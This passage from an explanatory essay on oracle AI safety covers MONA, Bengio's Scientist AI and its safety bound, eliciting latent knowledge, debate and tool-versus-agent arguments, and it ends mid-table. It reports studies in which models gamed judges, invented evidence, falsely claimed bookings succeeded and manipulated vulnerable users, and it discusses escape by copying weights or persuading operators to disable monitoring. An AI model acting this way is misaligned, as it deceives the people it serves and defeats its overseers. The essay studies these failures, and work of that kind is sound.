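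This limits what the agent can achieve. With perfect approval, MONA would find the best possible strategy, and with approval based on an expert's estimates of future reward, it would do at least as well as the expert. But an overseer would probably have marked down move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players first took for a mistake. A MONA agent would therefore have had little incentive to learn it. Because of this limitation, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking. They meant it for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow.

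MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected result. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users either, because a single flattering reply is enough to earn approval.

This limitation is serious for an oracle because a step lasts until the agent gets a reward or a response. An oracle could write a ten-page report in a single step, and it has an incentive to make the report persuasive because the overseer's approval is part of its reward. Operators could approve each paragraph separately, but the oracle could still flatter them in each one. Short steps would help more against escape, if copying the oracle out of the box took many actions and the overseer could recognise any of them as suspicious.

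A model might carry out a long plan even if MONA gives it no incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers have given the model a lasting character through other training, it may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

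## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in what happens?

Short episodes and unread answers limit what a system can gain by influencing people, but they don't remove goals it may have picked up in earlier training. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) want to stop such goals from forming at all. Their paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing any goals. One part generates theories about the world, and another uses those theories to answer questions. People could use it for research, or to check actions proposed by AI agents they don't trust.

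Much earlier work on oracles is about how to contain a finished system that may already have preferences. Bengio's group would train the system inside the box so that it is unlikely to develop preferences. If this works, a hole in the box matters less because the system has no reason to use it. But operators who trust the training may build a box that is too weak to contain the system if the training fails.

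*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as a combination of intelligence, available actions and goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. According to the paper, a classifier trained in the usual way to fit its observations has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developers artificially double the weight of one category. A box limits only the available actions. Scientist AI would limit them too, but it is also meant to be intelligent without having goals.

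Its central component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns a probability. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a formal argument for the Predictor's safety.

### Recording who said what

People write to persuade, entertain and deceive. A language model that learns to continue their text may learn to imitate those aims. Scientist AI's designers would therefore rewrite the training text as statements that are true whatever the author wanted. They would enter direct measurements, program outputs and proven results as facts, and record everything else as something a particular source said at a particular time and place.

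For example, Bengio and colleagues cite a Flat Earth Society web page that claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The record of this claim is true because the society did make it. "The Earth constantly accelerates upward" is a separate statement that nobody has entered as a fact, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability.

A component called the Explainer helps the Predictor learn about such statements by suggesting possible reasons for each record. One of them must always be that the claim is true. Suppose a company says that its new drug works. The Predictor starts with a 30% chance that it does, and estimates that the company would make the claim with probability 0.9 if the drug works and 0.6 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives

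(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39.

If the company would claim that the drug works whether or not it does, a thousand repetitions of the claim add almost no evidence. A model that imitates text would still become more likely to say that the drug works. The rewriting also lets an operator ask whether the drug works instead of what people would say about it.

Nobody has yet shown that this rewriting can be done reliably on a large scale. Bengio and colleagues list what it must achieve but give no algorithm. They also need factual statements to keep their ordinary meaning in fields where the data contain little except claims. If "the drug works" came to mean "respected people say the drug works", the Predictor would be imitating people again. Asked after a talk which part might prove hard, Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, named this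 kind of drift in meaning. (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to report what it knows.)

### A target fixed by the data

The Predictor's training target is the Bayesian posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe after starting with broad initial beliefs *P*₀ and learning the *n* records in a fixed dataset *D*ₙ:

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ).

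Here *y* is the statement the Predictor is asked about, and *x* is whatever it is asked to assume. The initial beliefs favour theories with short descriptions. The training loss is zero only if all the Predictor's answers match *P*ₙ. Bengio and colleagues call this target honest because the formula doesn't depend on what people do with the answer. An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong if the data are misleading or incomplete.

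A fixed target removes one motive for escape. Unlike the oracle in the share-price example, the Predictor has no use for a database outside the box. Its best answer is the probability its existing data support, so if that is 0.3, it gains nothing from evidence that would move the probability to 0.9. Fornasiere and colleagues expect the Predictor to average over theories that fit the data equally well, with no drive to run an experiment that would decide between them.

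No computer can calculate this posterior exactly for so many statements. The trained Predictor will therefore make errors, and the safety argument has to show that those errors are unlikely to add up to a plan.

### What training may not use

A predictor that can influence events may make its own forecasts come true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup. He can make an accurate forecast by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. Consequence-invariant training is meant to avoid rewarding a predictor for this kind of behaviour. Under this method, nothing in the training process may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers.

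This rules out training on users' approval, since approval is one of those effects. It also rules out some ordinary engineering decisions, such as choosing between saved versions of a model, or checkpoints, by their accuracy in real use. Suppose one checkpoint of the bank-run forecaster announces the honest 0.5, and another announces 0, which has a lower expected loss. If developers try both with real depositors and keep the one with the smaller error, they select the manipulative version, even if nothing rewarded influence before that. Bengio and colleagues require developers to compare checkpoints using only the fixed dataset.

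Training also must not depend on the predicted effects of the predictor's forecasts. Bengio warns that a predictor trained to reduce its future errors could learn to bias its forecasts so that engineers give it more computing power.

Developers are allowed to record what happens after a release and train later predictors on it, but not to choose a predictor because they liked the effects of its answers. A company would find this rule hard to follow, because dropping products that customers dislike could select predictors by their effects, as in the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied.

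The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training may correct its errors about what would happen, but must not reward it for making something happen.

Bengio and colleagues also define this property mathematically. Let σ be any way of exchanging possible futures that leaves the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged. A predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant if

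*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

for every such exchange.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a point that moves one step left or right along a line. If the predictor gives a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the point will move right, that becomes the actual probability, so the predictor can steer the point. But exchanging left and right leaves the rules unchanged, so an invariant predictor must give a move right from position 3 the same probability as a move left from position −3. At position 0, it must give each direction a probability of 1/2. It can still steer the point towards 0, because pushing inwards from both sides is symmetrical, but it can't steer it towards 5 from everywhere, because that would require pushing right at 0. They acknowledge that their definition rules out only some goals.

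They prove that the posterior is invariant in this sense. They also require the training process to be invariant, but say this is hard to test from a system's behaviour. It is also not fully settled how the mathematical definition relates to the plain rule about training signals.

### Forecasts that change events

Scientist AI separates predicting the effect of a forecast from deciding which forecast to publish. The Predictor learns to answer questions of the form "if the system announced *q*, how likely would *y* be?" For the bank, a good Predictor would answer 0.1 + 0.8*q*. The scaffold, which is ordinary code outside the network, then searches for a fixed point, which here is 0.5. The Predictor only has to predict how depositors would react, so it gains nothing from the lower loss that an announcement of 0 would bring.

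This moves the choice between several fixed points into the scaffold but doesn't eliminate it. In the founder's case, forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate once announced. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to choose by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm. If the designers count a failed startup as a harm, the scaffold will announce 0.9. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, perhaps by picking the least committal forecast. On one reading that is 0.8, the least certain. People can inspect either rule, which is an advantage over a preference hidden in a network, but both rules still affect what happens to the startup.

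If there is no fixed point, as in the Covid-19 example, the scaffold can release the forecast that comes closest to being one.

Like Heitzig's oracle, the Predictor must also predict how people would react to announcements that nobody has made. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases of self-fulfilling prediction and adding the results to the data. This may teach the network the general idea, but it won't show how a particular bank's depositors would behave. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such questions accurately is an open problem. The 2025 proposal also discusses forecasting a simulated world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no effect, much as Holtman's planning model does. Heitzig's objection to counterfactual oracles also applies here, because the forecast describes a different world from the one its reader lives in.

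### Withholding risky answers

A system with no preferences about outcomes also has no objection to helping a poisoner. The designers therefore choose a harmful event *H*, and before releasing an answer the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely *H* is with and without the release. It compares the two using log-odds, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if

logit *Q*(*H* | release) − logit *Q*(*H* | withhold) ≥ α.

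The designers choose the threshold α. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance of harm if the user learns this. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by roughly 42, a difference of about 3.7 in log-odds. Under any sensible threshold, the scaffold would withhold the answer.

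A check on each answer can miss small risks that accumulate. With α at 0.01, a thousand answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.009 would all pass. If the increases added up, they would multiply the odds of harm by about 8,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, *A*_safe, on the total increase in log-odds over the whole period of use. They assume that a perfectly honest posterior behind the guardrail would stay within this limit, and say that designers would have to check this for each application. The guardrail also treats withholding an answer as the safe option, which is wrong when the answer would have been a timely warning.

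### The bound

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a randomly initialised network is too disorganised to have a persistent goal, and that the posterior has none either. A goal could still appear somewhere between the two. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than *A*_safe, as judged by the posterior. Their theorem states that at any step of training

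P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

Each predictor that random initialisation could produce belongs to a narrow band of predictors with about the same training loss. *R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. *C*_bad is an upper bound on how many times larger training can make that fraction within any band. If *R*_shell is one in a billion and *C*_bad is a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

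After training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most *C*_bad times its initial value, and so at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average over the bands, so it can't exceed that bound either. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that either factor is small.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the mathematical model |
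| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell | Proved, if a finite *C*_bad exists |
| With unlimited computation, the guarded Predictor becomes as safe as the guarded posterior | Follows if training converges on the posterior |
| The guarded posterior is itself safe enough | Assumed |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss (*R*_shell is small) | Argued |
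| Training doesn't make them much more common (*C*_bad is small) | Argued |

The case for a small *R*_shell is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would cause such harm only by misjudging 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

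Whether the errors are independent matters a great deal, though. If one predictor in a thousand had learned that gently worded replies are harmless, that single mistake could produce all 10,000 errors. About one predictor in a thousand would then be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in an appendix. Their estimate of how rare harmful errors are can break down if those errors barely affect the training loss.

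The estimate also depends on how many errors the harm requires. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that a single wrong prediction is unlikely to cause, unless the error is very large. Their examples include escape, such as copying the system's weights to an outside server or persuading operators to turn off monitoring. But if the guardrail had to approve only one bad command for the weights to get out, the same calculation would give a dangerous fraction of 1%. The argument therefore works much better for harms that require many errors, such as the slow manipulation of many people, than for a quick escape that requires only one.

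For *C*_bad, the question is whether training could find the rare dangerous predictors. Bengio compares them to winning strategies in Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a player needs about a hundred good moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Programs still learn to win at Go because their training rewards winning. Rarity therefore protects against dangerous predictors only if training provides no information that could lead to them.

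Consequence-invariant training removes the direct clue, but an accidental one might remain. Training favours some networks over others based on features such as the slope and curvature of the loss, and these could happen to be related to how dangerous a network is. Bengio and colleagues expect any such relationship to be weak. They propose testing whether these features help identify dangerous predictors among those with similar losses.

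Nobody can calculate either factor directly. Researchers could train many predictors independently and look for dangerous ones within a narrow band of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that *R*_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Sampling networks at random won't help much, because hardly any of them predict well enough to fall in the low-loss bands that matter.

### What the argument leaves out

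The bound concerns hidden goals in the Predictor itself. It doesn't cover a person who uses honest answers to do harm, or a mistake caused by too little data or computing power. It also doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal, because what counts as dangerous depends on the posterior. If the data contain no evidence that a chemical is toxic, a recipe for it counts as safe.

Bengio and colleagues also exclude agents built on top of the Predictor, and multiple predictors that interact, as Rubi and Johannes's two semiconductor oracles do. They assume that nobody has rigged the initial beliefs or the dataset to make the posterior itself harmful, and they leave attacks through the wording of questions to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which accompanied the safety paper, calls the argument a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute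 guarantee.

### Hidden goals in the weights

Some critics doubt that a good predictor can lack goals. In the discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one participant argued that the best predictor is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning it chooses outputs for their results, because consequentialist reasoning works in many situations while simpler rules fail outside the ones they fit. Another participant objected that the first was imagining an advanced agent already trapped in a box, whereas developers normally make a predictor by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating.

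Bengio and colleagues accept that a hidden optimiser might form in the Predictor's weights. They argue that it would either show up in the explanations the system must give in ordinary language, or have to make coordinated errors that raise the training loss. The Predictor also keeps no memory of earlier questions, which makes a long scheme harder to carry out. They admit that the Predictor might never put some of its knowledge into words.

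Their reply again depends on how many errors the harm requires, and it works best against a goal that requires constant lying. If a predictor lied only about one decisive question, its average loss would barely rise. Bengio and colleagues require a minimum share of training questions to be about safety, but a single false answer would still be a tiny part of the total.

### Cost, timing and the demand for agents

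Robert Wiblin raised several practical objections when he interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026. A Scientist AI as large as the leading commercial models would cost billions of dollars to train from scratch. LawZero had raised about $35 million and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support. Bengio replied that developers could reuse most existing techniques and data, since the main changes are to the training objective and the form of the data.

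Starting the Predictor from a trained language model is the easiest way to reuse existing work, but it weakens the safety argument. Bengio and colleagues say not to do this, though they think experiments that do could provide useful evidence. Their bound depends on the fraction of initial networks that are dangerous. A language model has already learned to imitate people, so nobody can assume that this fraction is as small as it would be for random networks.

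The project could also arrive too late to matter, because other companies' systems are improving quickly. Bengio told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of human extinction justifies trying an approach with no guarantee of success, and that a predictor could serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents before a full Scientist AI exists. The risk of extinction is a good reason to fund the research but doesn't make it any faster. The guardrail better addresses the timing problem, because it only has to estimate whether an action is harmful, not match the agent at everything else.

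Wiblin also asked why companies weren't investing in the design if, as Bengio believes, it might make AI more capable as well as more honest. Bengio said fierce competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their current methods, and conceded that he hadn't yet published the mathematics.

Customers mostly want agents, and the Predictor isn't one. Bengio says people could turn it into one by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety rule, and then taking the best action. He says he can extend the safety guarantees to such an agent, but the 2026 theorem doesn't cover it.

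The extension is hard because an agent searches for actions that score well, and some actions score well only because the Predictor is wrong about them. If the guardrail misjudges one dangerous plan in 100,000, an agent that considers a million dangerous plans will find about ten that pass. If those plans also look the most effective, the agent will choose one of them. Bengio recognises that designers would have to stop agents from exploiting the guardrail's mistakes, and says he has plans for this.

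### Is there a working system?

The 2026 safety paper reports no experiments with a trained Predictor. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale. LawZero has started building parts of Scientist AI, but none of these publications reports a complete system whose behaviour could be compared with the theory.

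## Will such a system still give accurate and useful answers?

An oracle with no interest in escaping or persuading anyone can still give bad answers. Suppose a city asks one which beach will be quietest on Sunday and posts the answer at every bus stop. The answer may be wrong because the oracle has too little data. It may also be correct but useless. A counterfactual oracle would name the beach that would have been quietest if nobody had read the answer, but the people who read it would fill that beach. People would discover either problem on Sunday, and the city could then improve the data or ask a different question, such as how crowded each beach would be after each possible announcement.

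A wrong but convincing answer is harder to deal with when it can't be checked against a later measurement. If operators ask whether a research plan is sound, for example, somebody has to judge the answer.

### What a judge's approval rewards

Suppose a fraction *c* of a system's answers are correct. The judge approves correct answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*. The average approval is

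*ct* + (1 − *c*)*f*.

Suppose half of a system's answers are right, and a judge approves 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge then approves 60% of all answers. Getting 60% of answers right instead of 50% would raise approval to 64%. Leaving accuracy at 50% but making the wrong answers persuasive enough that the judge approves 60% of them would raise it to 70%. Training that rewards approval therefore favours persuasion in this case. If the judge can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, being correct doesn't raise approval.

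In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models using rewards that imitated human judgement, then asked people to check the answers. The evaluators had three minutes for a question about a long text and ten for a computer program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41% of its answers before training and 65% after training with one version of the reward.

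The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the text. In programming, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, because they had found that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests, although nobody had asked it to mislead anyone. People with more time would probably have caught more of the errors, but a more capable model might also have hidden them better.

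AI judges have the same weakness. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small models on school mathematics, rewarding them when another model, the judge, accepted their solutions. In one run, the judge's acceptance rate on new problems rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a stronger judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. But the stronger judge still accepted a solution that correctly counted three people's pictures as 5, 8 and 28 and then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

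The larger of the two models improved by about five points when Wang rewarded it for matching the answer key. The smaller one still showed no clear gain, so the judge wasn't the only reason it had failed to improve. Both models are far smaller than commercial ones, so these figures can't be used to predict how quickly a commercial model would learn to fool its judge.

### Asking the model what it knows

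A system may know that an answer is misleading even if the judge doesn't, so the judge might try asking it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond to explain why this is difficult. An AI operates the vault's many locks and machines. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out one that leads to footage people like.

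Some sequences keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it but leave the camera showing a diamond. To predict that footage correctly, the model has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. This is latent knowledge, information that the model uses but doesn't output.

The designers add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters would do equally well:

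| Scene | What the camera shows | Reporter that translates what the model knows | Reporter that predicts what a person would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes the diamond | Empty stand | No | No |
| A skilled thief takes it and fakes the footage | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only scenes like the first two, because people can't label the third correctly. Both reporters therefore have the same training error, and the data don't determine which one the designers get. Labeling mistakes favor the reporter that imitates people. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 scenes, that reporter matches all 10,000 labels, while the honest one matches only 9,950.

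An automatic scorer doesn't solve this problem by itself. An oracle could earn a perfect score for predicting what the camera will show even if its owner lost the diamond. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on adding sensors faster than an AI can find ways around them. They look for a training method that would work in the worst case, and test each proposal by trying to invent a situation in which it fails. An ordinary network might well learn to report honestly, but they argue that good training results wouldn't prove it had.

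Researchers at the Alignment Research Center hoped in 2021 to make significant progress within a year on getting AI systems to report what they know. The center then ran a prize for new ideas. One strategy in *ELK prize results* was to penalise a reporter, the part of the system that answers questions, if its internal workings helped another model predict what people would believe. But an honest reporter also has to know how people think and use words, so the penalty might fall on it too.

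Another approach is to look for signs of deception inside the network. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly detected when a model deliberately trained to write flawed code was doing so. But it did no better than chance on their own models, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. Scientist AI's designers hope to avoid the problem by separating facts from claims in the training data.

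### Debate

Designers can reward a second system for exposing the first one's mistakes, instead of relying on the first to be frank. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AIs take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that a false claim will lose because the opponent can point out the flaw, even if the judge would never have found it alone.

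Debate is attractive because a judge can settle a huge argument by following a tiny part of it. Suppose a claim depends on ten levels of supporting points, with ten possible objections at each level. That makes ten billion lines of argument. In a debate, the opponent picks the most damaging objection at each level, so the judge follows only one line. Irving and colleagues compare this to complexity theory, where a judge with limited time can settle any problem in NP by checking a single proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger and includes working out who wins many kinds of board game.

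"AI safety via debate" also tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only a few pixels, chosen by the debaters. When it saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Real debaters are imperfect, so a dishonest one might build an argument so complicated that an honest opponent can't find the mistake in time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives conditions under which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected score even if its computing time is limited. The theorem is about the best available strategies, so it doesn't show that training would find them or that a human judge would apply the rules correctly.

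The most relevant test is probably a training experiment at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a language model to solve hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a critique by the model that wrote the solution, and the reward for the critique rose as the judge's confidence in the solution fell. The researchers used the answer key only for measurement.

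Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, although the judge's approval kept rising. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and was doing so almost every time by 60% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate with a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key.

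The two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more for an oracle, because operators who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training. In early trials, though, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit its word count. They think a debater will learn to exploit the judge by default unless designers restrict the players. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them.

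Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps, using programming problems and visual puzzles. They tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge, without training either. In three pairs, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher out of 100 with debate than when it heard only the system defending its own answer. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

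The other two pairs showed no gain. In those, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge largely stopped checking for itself. One judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Where debate did help, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than from later rounds. Elasky and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

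People may benefit more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across several experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people chose the correct statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Among those who questioned a single AI arguing for one side, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

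The improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6% isn't far above chance, and this group started below chance. Combining people's votes, weighted by confidence, did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. An operator who made dangerous decisions with 65% accuracy would still be wrong about one time in three.

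### Tools and agents

Even an accurate oracle will do little good if everyone prefers AI systems that act. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting what he called tool AI. The discussion post *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. A tool works out which action would maximise some quantity, then reports that action, its likely effects and the alternatives in a form people can understand. An agent does the same calculation and carries out the action.

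*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* gives the example of asking a tool AI and an agent AI to prevent human suffering. The calculation produces two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases, and a person using the tool sees both before anything happens. Karnofsky's own example, which the post quotes, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than people do but doesn't pursue a goal. He thought most software already worked this way, so designers wouldn't need to trap a dangerous agent in a box.

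Yudkowsky replied that a tool which plans for the whole world would still pose most of the same difficulties as an agent. People can check a route because they know what a good route is and a map shows nearly everything that matters about it. A plan to cure a disease might have millions of effects, and choosing which ones to mention would require the tool to model what its readers care about. If it also searched for the explanation they would find clearest or most acceptable, that explanation could mislead them. Using a tool instead of an agent, as Karnofsky suggested, removes the danger of a system acting before anybody has looked at its plan, but it helps much less if people can't understand the plan.

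The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that owners have an economic reason to let a tool AI act without waiting for instructions. Agents are faster because they don't wait for people, and they can also become more capable by choosing which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth the time. As an alternative, Drexler (2019) proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* that many specialised AI services could together provide general abilities, without one agent pursuing a single goal. That might recover some of the capability that tools give up, but a customer could still connect the services and let them run unattended.

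Suppose a task needs 200 commands and an oracle takes two seconds to write each one. An operator who spends a minute checking each command before typing it in needs almost three and a half hours. A program that runs the commands immediately finishes in under seven minutes. The operator can save some time by typing in whatever the oracle prints without reading it, but then she is doing what the program does, only more slowly. She and the oracle together are then an agent by Karnofsky's definition, even though the oracle still only answers questions, and the box, though unchanged, no longer limits what those answers can do.

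Many commercial agents work in much the same way. A language model outputs text, and a program runs some of that text as commands and feeds the results back to the model. By 2026 developers were selling such agents widely, especially for programming, and Kenton and colleagues note that people may need help judging the long records of what coding agents have done. Branwen was right that customers would want systems that act. Converting a question-answering model into an agent also turned out to be easy, which counts against relying on the distinction between the two as a lasting safeguard.

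Some users need only an answer, so the spread of agents doesn't show that they are better for every purpose. A mathematician may want a proof, or a company may want a second opinion on whether its agent's next command is dangerous. Oracles can compete when a few answers are very valuable and someone has time to check them, but they are at a serious disadvantage in work that takes hundreds of small steps, where reading every answer takes more effort than the work itself.

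## Do trained systems have the preferences their designers intended?

Once a program runs whatever an oracle prints, safety depends heavily on what the oracle's network has learned to pursue. The oracle designs specify a reward or a loss. Training runs the network on many examples and adjusts its parameters towards outputs that would have scored better. This doesn't copy the specification into the network, and networks with different goals can earn the same score, as with the two reporters for the diamond vault.

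Suppose designers train a counterfactual oracle on 10,000 questions inside a sealed computer. One possible network tries to predict the quantity in the question. Another tries to get the highest score by any available means. A third tries to keep the operators using it, and forecasts accurately for that reason. If all three give the same 10,000 forecasts, the designers have no reason, based on the scores, to expect the first network rather than the others. Their behavior would differ only if the network found a way to alter its score or learned that the operators were about to replace it.

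The second and third networks are examples of inner misalignment. Designers can fix flattery learned from a reward for approval by changing the reward, but these networks could arise even under a flawless reward. Outsiders often can't distinguish inner misalignment from a badly chosen reward, because they don't know exactly what a company rewarded.

Bengio and colleagues argue that AI systems acquire unintended goals partly by imitating human text, which may pass on drives such as self-preservation, and partly through later training that rewards outputs for their effects on the people who judge them.

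Nobody can reliably determine a network's goals from its parameters, so researchers infer them from behaviour, which usually has several possible explanations. A model that resists shutdown might be protecting its task, as instrumental convergence predicts. It might also be imitating stories about machines that fight back, misunderstanding its instructions, or reacting to something odd about the test. Changing the circumstances can help separate these explanations. For example, clearer instructions should remove a misunderstanding, and resistance that serves a task should stop when it no longer helps the model complete that task.

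### What users' ratings can teach

Training that rewards manipulation can quickly produce it, at least in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations began from 128,000 different openings and covered therapy, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

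The model had already had safety training, and at first almost all its replies were acceptable, apart from some in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage violence or drug use when users wanted encouragement.

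Few real patients would reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues also tried making only some of the users vulnerable. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.

A made-up example shows why training favours giving harmful replies only to vulnerable users. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a harmful reply raises their average rating from 0.5 to 0.9 but lowers everyone else's from 0.8 to 0.1. The overall average is then 0.116 if the model gives harmful replies to everyone, 0.794 if it gives them to nobody, and 0.802 if it gives them only to vulnerable users. The last policy gets a slightly higher rating than giving no harmful replies, and it is hard to detect. A tester who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

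The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from that data worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The simulation probably made manipulation easier to learn than it would be with real users. The descriptions of vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the researchers call the setup for risky advice unrealistic. But imitation of human text can't fully explain the manipulation, because the model had already been trained on that text before the ratings changed its behaviour. The result doesn't require inner misalignment either, since the ratings rewarded what the model learned.

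In the therapy and politics settings, the model wrote only one reply, so neither a short episode nor MONA's step-by-step approval would have removed the incentive to manipulate. A counterfactual oracle's reward would have removed it, because that reward does not depend on any reader's reaction.

Williams and colleagues also let trained models reason privately before replying. Some of the reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but more often it consisted of excuses for whatever behaviour the ratings had encouraged. Training had never used or rewarded written reasoning, so a model asked why it gave an answer may offer a justification it constructed afterwards.

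### How persuasive an oracle could be

Simulated users may be easier to influence than people, but current models are also very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

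| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion they produced | AI's lead over them |
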